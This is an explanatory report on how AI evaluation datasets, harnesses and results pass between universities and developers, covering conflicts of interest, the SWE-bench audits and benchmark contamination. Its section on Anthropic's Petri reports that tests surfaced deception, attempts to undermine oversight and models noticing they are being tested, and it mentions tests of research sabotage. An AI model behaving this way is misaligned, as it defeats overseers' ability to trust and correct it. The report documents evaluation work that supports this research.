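# Sharing AI evaluation methods and datasets between academia and AI developers: benefits, conflicts of interest and norms

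## Who tests AI models, and what they share

Companies that build AI models test them before release, and university groups, non-profit organisations and government institutes test them too. Companies often use questions written by these outside groups to measure how good a new model is at chemistry or computer hacking. The outside groups need a company's permission to examine a model that is not yet public, and some also need its funding. This exchange produces better tests and gives the public some check on what companies claim about their products, but it also gives each company considerable influence over how its own models are tested.

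### One question and its score

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the terms in roughly this way, but usage varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is guidance from government testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It uses "evaluation" to mean the set of tasks itself, and notes in a footnote that other people call this a benchmark.

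Benchmarks consist of test items, such as this invented one, which is much easier than anything in current use: "A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. How many minutes does the journey take?" The answer key says 155, and the scoring rule gives one point for that number and nothing for any other reply. A model that answers "2 hours 35 minutes" has done the sum correctly but gets no point, unless whoever wrote the rule allowed for answers in that format.

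A model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an evaluator asks a question five times and the model answers correctly three times. The average score is 0.6, but the score is 1 if the evaluator counts the question as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, a convention called pass@5. Both scores are valid. The average measures how reliably the model solves the problem, and pass@5 measures whether it can solve it at all.

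Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving medical advice, have no single right answer. For these, evaluators write a rubric listing what a reply must contain to earn each grade, and they often have another AI model grade the replies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

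The evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs the test and scores the answers. For the train question, it sends the text, perhaps offers the model a calculator, picks the number out of the reply, applies the rule and keeps a log. Two well-known harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot, include many public benchmarks.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and safety findings. The model that an outsider tested for the system card may differ from the one that customers get. Before launch, outsiders often test a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and developers keep adjusting the model after saving it, including after launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 companies frequently updated their systems without letting outside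 testers examine them again.

### First, second and third parties

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, sorts testers by their relation to the developer. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, it hires contractors to do so. In third-party testing, the testers are neither staff nor contractors, and the report lists three advantages of this approach. Thousands of people are willing to do it, far more than any company could employ. They come from a wider range of places, professions and backgrounds than a company's staff, so they notice different faults. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

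That last criterion makes organisations hard to classify. A university group that pays for ordinary access to a public model and publishes what it finds is clearly a third party. If the same group takes a grant from the developer and signs a secrecy agreement, it becomes much more like a contractor. METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI models can do without human help, has reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Such a review depends on the company's cooperation, which usually comes with an agreement. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not depend on developers for income, but they too have tested models before release because the developers chose to let them.

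So the three labels describe particular tests better than they describe organisations. In looser everyday usage, a "third-party evaluator" is generally any person or body outside the developer that tests its models, whatever agreements the two have signed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, uses the term this way for METR and for Apollo Research, another specialist testing organisation. This usage is convenient, but it means that readers who see "third-party" on a system card learn very little about how free the tester was.

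### Four things to share

Testers and developers exchange test items, testing software, access to the model, and results. A different party tends to control each.

University groups and non-profits often write the test items, and the writers control them at first. Universities are strong here partly because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, researchers can write many tests without access to the model that will be tested. Publication ends most of the writers' control. Questions on the open web can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model may then score well because it has already been trained on the answers. Writers can keep some questions or answers private to prevent this, but the test is then harder for others to inspect. A few subjects call for secrecy anyway, since a detailed question about making a weapon may itself help somebody make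 one.

Software is the easiest of the four to share. Anybody can run a public harness such as Inspect, so its authors gain little leverage over those who use it. But two teams can run the same questions through the same harness and get different scores if their settings differ, such as the wording of the instructions, the time the model has to reason, or the company hosting it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the host, the exact code version and every relevant setting. Outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's published score without these details.

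Developers have the most control over access to the model. Some release a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can then run and study it. Most leading US developers keep the weights of their best models private. Outsiders then usually get black-box access, which only lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs. Deeper access covers anything beyond that, such as the model's written reasoning, its weights, its training data or the company's internal documents. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, while a small but growing number of projects with government institutes had deeper access. Even black-box access comes with conditions. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher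 who exposes a flaw risks losing their account or facing legal action.

Results generally belong to whoever ran the test. An academic who tests a public model can normally publish the results. If the model is unreleased, the academic's contract with the developer may determine who publishes what and when. The developer holds the results of its internal tests and decides which to include in the system card.

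Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail developers and third parties report about their evaluations, though only for social effects such as bias, privacy and energy use. They graded 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Grades ran from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party work averaged 2.64. Part of the gap comes from how the team collected its material. It found third-party papers by searching for each topic and kept only those that had passed peer review, whereas a developer's report received a zero for every topic it left out. A detailed report could also get a high grade even if the test itself was unsound.

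Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. One developer the team interviewed said that such tests often go ahead only when they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Outsiders can make up for some of this by testing for bias themselves, but they cannot tell from a model's replies where its training data came from, or how the company treated the workers who labelled that data and screened it for harmful content. Only about 8 per cent of the developers' reports mentioned those workers.

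### What each side wants from the other

Developers mostly want expertise and credibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says the possible benefits of outside assessment include confirming safety claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing a company's own knowledge. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed, and a credible outside check can help win over cautious business customers and government buyers.

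Academics and non-profits want to work on the most capable models, which few of them could afford to build. Many also want their tests to be influential, and a benchmark has much more influence once the leading companies report scores on it. Some developers offer free credits for using their models in safety research, but credits run out, so a tester who relies on them has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

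| | Hopes to gain | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Outside expertise, credibility, early warning of faults | Damaging findings, leaks of trade secrets, delay before a launch |
| University group or non-profit | Access to models, money or free credits, wide use of its tests | Loss of access, limits on publication, doubts about its impartiality |

### Conflicts of interest and independence

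A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias how a test is designed, run or reported. The tie counts as a conflict even if the person who has it behaves impeccably, because readers can't check that.

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest because it also wants to sell the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can happen on time. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records. Using outside evaluators reduces this conflict but can create another. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has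 a reason to produce favourable assessments.

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least disclose any potential conflict of interest, their purpose, their methods, the exact model and settings, and the limits of their results. Disclosure works reasonably well for financial conflicts, since readers who know who paid can discount the findings accordingly. It does much less about the central problem, that the developer controls the model and can therefore influence which tests are possible.

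A university group may want to know whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. If the public version refuses to answer the group's questions, the refusals do not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking it, and somebody may later find a way around the safeguards. The group therefore needs a version with few or no safeguards, and if the model's weights are secret, only the developer can supply one. If the developer declines, the most important test does not happen. This involves no falsified result or pressure on a researcher, and it leaves no biased finding for readers to discount.

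Developers can have good reasons to decline requests for outside access. A version without safeguards is dangerous if misused, and an unreleased model is a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for far deeper outside access than exists now, accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. But it limits what outsiders can learn just as much whatever the motive, so a definition of independence has to cover more than the evaluator's honesty.

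In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set out three necessary conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators must choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence. They must also have the practical means to run and repeat the tests, and an institution stable enough to keep the work going over time. Adan and her co-authors drew on AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, and developed their ideas in a study of African evaluation projects and of joint tests by government institutes.

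The definition covers influence from the developer and from whoever supplies the computing power, data or money, so a cloud company's free credits raise the same question as an AI company's grant. It also separates the freedom to publish from the freedom to repeat a test, which people often conflate. A professor who can publish anything she likes cannot repeat her test on a model released in June if her credits expire in March. A well-funded contractor with months of deep access can repeat the test as often as it likes, but still falls short of the definition if the developer has to approve its report.

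## How open testing tools and datasets pass between universities and labs

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, has one of the best-documented histories among the benchmarks that universities and AI developers have shared. Researchers at Princeton University built it in 2023, OpenAI repaired it in 2024, and most leading developers came to report scores on it. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised others to stop too.

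### SWE-bench, from Princeton to the labs

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted problems harder than the short programming exercises then in use. They found them on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Users of a program report a bug or request a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. A merged pull request supplies a problem, a human solution and often tests, which are small programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should.

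The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the issue text and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. The change counts as a solution only if it passes both the tests for the fix and the older tests that check that nothing else broke.

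Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, got the best result at the time, solving 1.96 per cent of the tasks. In 2023, a benchmark that hard seemed to leave years of room for progress. It also took little work to build, because nobody had to write questions or mark answers. But programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests could reject a different solution that also worked.

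OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities, so a test that wrongly failed a model could lead the company to underestimate the model's abilities. For the repair described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any task that at least one of them rated 2 or 3 on either measure or flagged for another major fault.

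This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. In one faulty task, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The tests passed only if the new code displayed a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. A model could therefore fix the reported problem and still fail the tests.

OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. Its own model GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original test and 33.2 per cent on the new one. Some of the rise could have come from easier tasks, since a smaller share of the new set would take a programmer more than an hour. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores still rose, most clearly among the easier ones. Removing broken tasks probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

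The Princeton group contributed the idea, the tasks and the scoring rule, and OpenAI contributed about 5,100 individual reviews, which few university groups could have organised. Together they wrote a new harness that runs each task in its own container, a sealed software environment, so that differences between computers no longer cause false failures. Jimenez and Yang co-wrote OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also published its instructions to the reviewers and all of their ratings, including those for the tasks it rejected.

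SWE-bench Verified quickly became popular. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, it was long the leading coding test, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads on it.

### When the company being tested corrects the test

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

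They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of the solution that the issue did not specify. One set of tests could be passed only if the model had created a function with a certain name, which the description did not mention. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. One of these tasks described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

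The engineers examined only 138 tasks, all of them hard for o3. They found flaws in 59.4 per cent of these, which is 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the full 500. That is still well above the 5 to 10 per cent estimated by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch had relied partly on the fact that three people had already checked every task, but those checks evidently missed many flaws.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, and the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. With leads this small, modest differences in what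 each model had seen during training could have decided the ranking.

OpenAI had a stake in both the 2024 repair and the 2026 audit. The repair doubled the score of its own model. The audit discredited a benchmark on which rivals were close behind, and The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated test can make competitors, especially those with open-weight models, look better than they are. Neither observation proves much about motive, because the repair removed obstacles for every developer's models and the audit exposed GPT-5.2 along with the others.

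A better reason for concern is that OpenAI looked for errors in tasks that a model had failed. That method finds tests that reject good work but not ones that accept bad work. The 2024 reviewers had also concentrated on tests that were too strict, although they could flag ones that were easy to cheat. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers the opposite error. It finds that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions it studied, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR adds that the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would have, so the result is better evidence about the scores than about the limits of the models.

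A company that checks only the tasks its model failed will tend to revise its scores upwards, even if it acts in good faith. OpenAI's stated concern was that it might underestimate a dangerous capability, and someone with that concern would look for overly strict tests first. But higher scores also benefit the company commercially, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. The best protection in this case was that OpenAI released every rating, so anyone who suspects it removed tasks for convenience can compare the 500 it kept with the ones it rejected.

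SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, has longer tasks, but they also come from the histories of software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

This time OpenAI also looked for tests that were too lenient. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 of these as broken, and human engineers put the number at 249. The engineers and agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

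Others had independently found faults in SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a check of the whole set and estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. The test's maintainers did not reply when sent these findings.

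| Audit | What the reviewers examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 random tasks from the original SWE-bench | 68.3% removed |
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | 5–10% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% |
| *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* | All of SWE-Bench Pro | 15–24% unsolvable |

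These rates measure different things. In 2024, one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI said the filter was probably too strict. But all of the audits found faults that the benchmarks' makers had missed, and developers were using these tests to compare their models.

### How a testing harness works

Unlike the SWE-bench harness, which runs a single benchmark, a general harness lets people run many different tests in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is among the most widely used general harnesses. In Inspect, an evaluation is a "task" with three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

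The documentation includes a small test of security advice. The dataset is a table with questions in one column and the right answers in the next. One question is about how to store passwords safely, and its answer calls for a strong method of scrambling them, with two examples. The solver gets the model's reply, here by telling the model to answer briefly, as an expert would, and then sending the question. The scorer grades the reply, in this case by asking an AI model whether it matches the answer column. Unless the user names another grader, the model under test grades its own replies, which is convenient for trying things out but a poor choice for a published comparison.

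Tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps, need a more complex solver. In a hacking exercise, Inspect sets up a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can do no harm, and hides a piece of text called a flag on it. The model runs a command, uses the output to choose the next one, and repeats this until it submits an answer. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.

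The person running the test decides which tools the model gets, how many answers it may submit and how long it may continue. These choices can greatly affect the score. In 2024 OpenAI noted that the older model GPT-4 had scored from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench, depending on the software around the model.

For every run, Inspect writes a log of the model, the settings, and each question, reply and score, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*. For several companies' models, the log also includes an ID for each request, so that an outside tester and a developer who disagree about a result can look up the same exchange. If somebody corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score along with the editor's name and reason. But the log is an ordinary file that its owner can also rewrite by other means, so it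 is much less useful for catching dishonest testers than for helping honest ones show their work.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers a harness mainly for testing models on sets of questions. According to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), it covers more than 60 standard academic benchmarks and uses public prompts so that different papers can report comparable scores. It is particularly convenient for researchers who run open-weight models on their own machines, and it can test partly trained versions of a model. Its users include NVIDIA and Cohere. EleutherAI still maintains it with help from volunteers. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, IBM and the AI developer Mistral, among others.

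Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released its harness, HELM, and also ran the tests itself and published the results on its own leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes measures of bias, toxicity and efficiency in addition to accuracy. HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix important bugs when they have time, and the leaderboards get no new evaluations.

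Anyone may copy HELM and continue it, because Stanford released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits reuse and modification with credit to the original. But whoever continues it will need new staff to keep the leaderboards up to date. Without maintenance, parts of the software will also stop working, since developers retire old models and change how outside programs connect to new ones.

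Inspect has firmer support for now. The UK AI Security Institute develops it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, states in *inspect-evals 0.30.0* that it now maintains the collection and accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Anyone can read and run the collection, but people without approval can no longer submit corrections to the code. If they find a fault, they can report it and send logs that demonstrate it.

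### Tools and methods that labs share

Developers also give away their own tests. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which tests AI models for bad behaviour such as deception. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation. One AI model, the auditor, plays out the situation with the model under test, and another, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it. Anthropic's *Petri* reports a first trial with 111 such instructions on 14 leading models, which brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to notice that they are being tested.

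In December 2025 Anthropic released a second open-source tool, Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri searches widely. Petri's third version connects the two tools. Anthropic has used Petri in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* also mentions a collaboration with OpenAI.

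The code is public, but outsiders can't always use it as well as a developer can. An optional addition to the third version makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in the real product. Outsiders can get these only if the developer publishes or shares them.

Petri also put Anthropic in an awkward position, since it had written a test that compares its own models with its competitors'. Anthropic has now handed development over to Meridian Labs, so that people across the industry will see the results as "neutral and credible". Anthropic no longer decides what future versions will test, but the existing scenarios and scoring criteria came from Anthropic, and it will take time for others to review them. Meridian Labs now develops both Petri and, with the British institute, Inspect, so a good deal of independent testing depends on one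 non-profit. If Meridian runs out of time or money, these tools could decline as HELM did.

Other organizations revise and reuse some of the datasets that labs release. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and researchers at Google, a competitor, produced a corrected and shortened version called SimpleQA Verified. The government institute behind Inspect now uses that version to teach people how to test models, as the first worked example in Inspect's documentation.

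OpenAI has been less open with GDPval, its test of professional work. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, trained reviewers grade the results, and OpenAI has published only some of the tasks. It argues that writing the tasks privately reduces the risk of contamination, but nobody outside OpenAI can audit the unpublished tasks the way several groups audited SWE-bench.

Universities supply labs with security tests too. Researchers at Stanford built Cybench from 40 tasks set in professional hacking competitions, and Anthropic has reported Cybench scores in its system cards. The UK AI Security Institute cites Cybench and SWE-bench in its documentation as typical tests of agents. The competitions recorded how long the first team took to solve each task, which provides a human reference point for the scores. When a developer runs Cybench on its own model, it is still conducting a first-party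 evaluation, even though researchers at a university built the test.

Labs can share methods as well as questions and software. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. Anyone can retrain such a model, including for harmful purposes, and the developer can't withdraw it once it is released. So before the release, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measured how dangerous it became. It showed its methods and test runs to outside assessors, including METR, and asked for criticism. The documentation published with the models lists which of the assessors' recommendations OpenAI adopted.

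A review like this takes far fewer resources than repeating the work, and it happens while the developer can still change its plans. The assessors could judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but they relied on OpenAI's own account of the results, so the review is better evidence about the method than about the measurements. The record of recommendations is useful to everyone else because it shows where a company and its critics disagreed, which system cards seldom do.

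### Benefits of sharing

The clearest benefit is that people find errors. The audits of SWE-bench are the most thorough example, but smaller corrections are frequent. Sutawika and colleagues list several in the May 2026 version of EleutherAI's harness. The software had been damaging answers that contained brackets in GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and leaving out the question in RACE, a reading test. Scores produced with the faulty code therefore did not measure performance on the intended tests.

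Shared software spread these mistakes to everyone who used it, but a private harness could have had the same mistakes, and far fewer people could have noticed them. Because the software has public version numbers, researchers who recorded the version they used can also work out whether they need to rerun a test.

Sharing also saves work. Apollo Research had built its own harness and run tens of thousands of test items on it, but abandoned it for Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it gives avoiding duplicated effort as one reason. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", and adds that METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes improvements in return. More than 240 people have contributed code. The institute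 has an interest in promoting Inspect, so the satisfied users it chose to cite are weak evidence by themselves. Apollo's decision is stronger evidence because it meant giving up software that already worked.

Maintained benchmark code probably saves the most work for small groups. Academics often publish the code for a benchmark and then move on to other projects, so anyone who wants to use it later has to get it working again. The maintainers of Inspect Evals bring such code up to a common standard and adjust it as users report problems. They say their users include the British and American government institutes, METR, and individual researchers.

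Shared tests let outsiders repeat a developer's results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports Epoch's own runs on the 484 of 500 tasks that it could run reliably on its computers. The SWE-bench team marks which leaderboard runs it performed or checked itself. It also publishes a ranking in which every model uses the same simple software, so that no developer gains an advantage from better tools.

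Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and it could reach that judgement because the tasks, the tests and the human solutions were all public.

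## How test questions are protected once they are shared

Publishing a test's questions and answers also lets anyone collecting training data copy them. Test writers have tried many ways to keep questions out of training data, from labelling their files to running tests on encrypted hardware. Each method leaves some way for questions to leak, and the stricter ones make it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good.

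### How questions get into training data

The simplest kind of contamination happens when a program that collects web pages for training data downloads a benchmark. Taking the benchmark down afterwards rarely helps, because other people will have copied the files or quoted the questions in papers and forum posts.

Developers can search their training data for passages that match test questions word for word and delete them, but this misses paraphrases and translations. The earlier question about a train that leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10 could reappear as one about a coach that sets off at 2.35 pm and gets in at ten past five. The two versions share hardly any words, but a model trained on one and its answer has an advantage on the other.

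A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test questions. Suppose it generates 10,000 timetable problems and trains a model on them. The model gets better at timetable sums, which is a real skill, so it is debatable whether this counts as contamination. But readers usually take a benchmark score as a sign of a broader skill, such as arithmetic, and the score is no longer good evidence of that. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that knowing the scoring rule can be enough to cause a similar problem. For example, if evaluators count only the share of harmful messages that a filter catches, a developer can get full marks with a filter that blocks everything.

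Questions can also leak during the test. To test a model whose weights are secret, an evaluator usually sends each question to the developer's computers through an API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. The questions arrive as plain text, which the developer can store. The answer key stays with the evaluator, but the developer's staff or a stronger model can often work out the answers. Stored questions could also end up in a later training set by accident, along with millions of ordinary conversations.

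*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of benchmark leaks. In 2024, Xu and co-authors found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, though the proportion may be quite different now. In 2026, Schaeffer and co-authors found that leaked data inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger, which suggests that the largest models' scores deserve the most suspicion.

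People who can search a model's training data can most easily check whether it contains the test. Outsiders seldom can search it, and this affects how they interpret impressive results. Bucknall and colleagues mention a well-known demonstration in which GPT-4 drew a unicorn using TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looks less remarkable to someone who knows that programmers have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online.

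Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can check whether it included test material by asking the model to recite that material, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A model that recites it has almost certainly seen it, but a model that fails to may still have learned the answers. If the developer reveals the probability the model assigns to each word, testers can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the file would not be expected to favor the published order.

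### Canary strings, gated downloads and contracts

A canary string is a long random code that test writers put in every file of a dataset. Since the code should appear nowhere else, a developer can find and delete any training document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, outsiders can tell that it trained on some text that included the code.

Canary strings protect against accidental copying into training data if the developer filters for them. They fail when someone reposts the questions without the string. They also don't protect questions that a developer logs during testing, because evaluators normally send the model only the question. A model that can reproduce a canary string may have learned it from a discussion of canary strings rather than from the test.

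A gated download requires people to log in, accept conditions or enter a password before they get the questions. This stops web crawlers, and a login gives the test's creators a record of who has a copy. Honest auditors can still get the questions with little extra effort. But the protection fails if a single user reposts the files, and an AI developer can register like anyone else.

Test writers can ask developers to agree not to train on the questions. Such an agreement gives a company's staff a clear rule and gives the evaluator grounds for complaint if they break it. However, it binds only the companies that sign, and the evaluator can rarely see the training data to check whether they complied. Google staff Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that contracts and a ban on logging "have long kept external test prompts confidential".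 *Double Blind Evals*, which the three wrote with others, adds that such arrangements could still fail by accident.

Under zero-data-retention terms, the company agrees to delete each prompt once the model has answered. If it does, it can't later train on the prompts, and no one can steal them from its records. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether developers gave outside evaluators these terms, or whether anyone could verify that a company was following them.

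Events in November 2026 gave some support to that worry. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos put fake secrets into two million prompts for companies that host AI models, then watched for anyone who used them. Dragos found three breaches, theft of prompts, and hosts that ignored zero-data-retention settings. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to such hosts, then dropped three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company removed 125 endpoints, or connections to hosted models, from its list of those eligible for zero retention, some only as a precaution.

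These findings about hosting companies show that a retention promise can fail without customers noticing, but they do not show that any developer broke its word to an evaluator. Fake secrets would also be less useful for catching a developer that trains on test questions. They can expose a thief who tries a stolen password, but training on a stored question leaves no sign that an outsider would see at the time.

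### Held-out sets

Evaluators can also keep some questions to themselves as a held-out set. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the held-out ones, it was probably trained on the shared ones. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, has a held-out set for this purpose.

How well the check works depends on the number of questions. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a benchmark without memorised answers. Its developer has 250 of the questions, and the model has memorised the answers to 50 of them (20 per cent). It gets those 50 right, plus 40 per cent of the remaining 200, or 80, for a total score of 130 out of 250 (52 per cent). On 50 held-out questions it scores 40 per cent on average, so memorisation has added 12 points to its score on the shared questions.

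Chance could also produce a gap of 12 points, since some sets of questions happen to suit a model better than others. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies for this reason. A score of p on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Adding the variances of the two scores and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 250 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 points

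Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. Here that would be about 15 points, so a gap of 12 is inconclusive. With 250 held-out questions, the standard error falls to 4.4 points and the threshold to about 9, and the gap shows. The measured gap will not be exactly 12 every time, so even the larger set sometimes misses the contamination:

| Held-out questions | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the gap passes the threshold |
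|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 points | 35% |
| 250 | 4.4 points | 77% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 93% |

Adding held-out questions helps less and less, because the score on the 250 shared questions is also uncertain. Milder contamination is far harder to detect. If the model had memorised only 5 per cent of the shared questions, its score on them would rise by 3 points, a gap that would reach the threshold only with about 2,100 questions in each set. A small held-out set can therefore expose heavy contamination, but a gap below the threshold is weak evidence that a model's score is sound.

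The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, so test writers should choose the held-out questions at random. Even a large, well-chosen held-out set will not reveal training on problems that resemble the test questions, because such training raises both scores by about the same amount.

Held-out questions also stop being secret from a developer once an evaluator sends them through that developer's API. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, therefore have a "semi-private" set for testing companies' models and a fully private set that they do not send through companies' APIs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set.

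Some test writers regularly replace their questions, because a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. But good questions are expensive to write, and new ones may be easier or harder than the old. If one model scores 60 per cent in March and another scores 65 per cent on new questions in June, the second model may just have had an easier test. Evaluators can check this by giving both models the June questions, if the older model is still available. Developers can also still train models on similar questions if the new ones keep a familiar format.

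A cheaper version is to write a large stock of questions at the start and release them gradually. For its safety test AILuminate, MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. Each prompt stays fully secret only until an evaluator first sends it to a model that someone else hosts.

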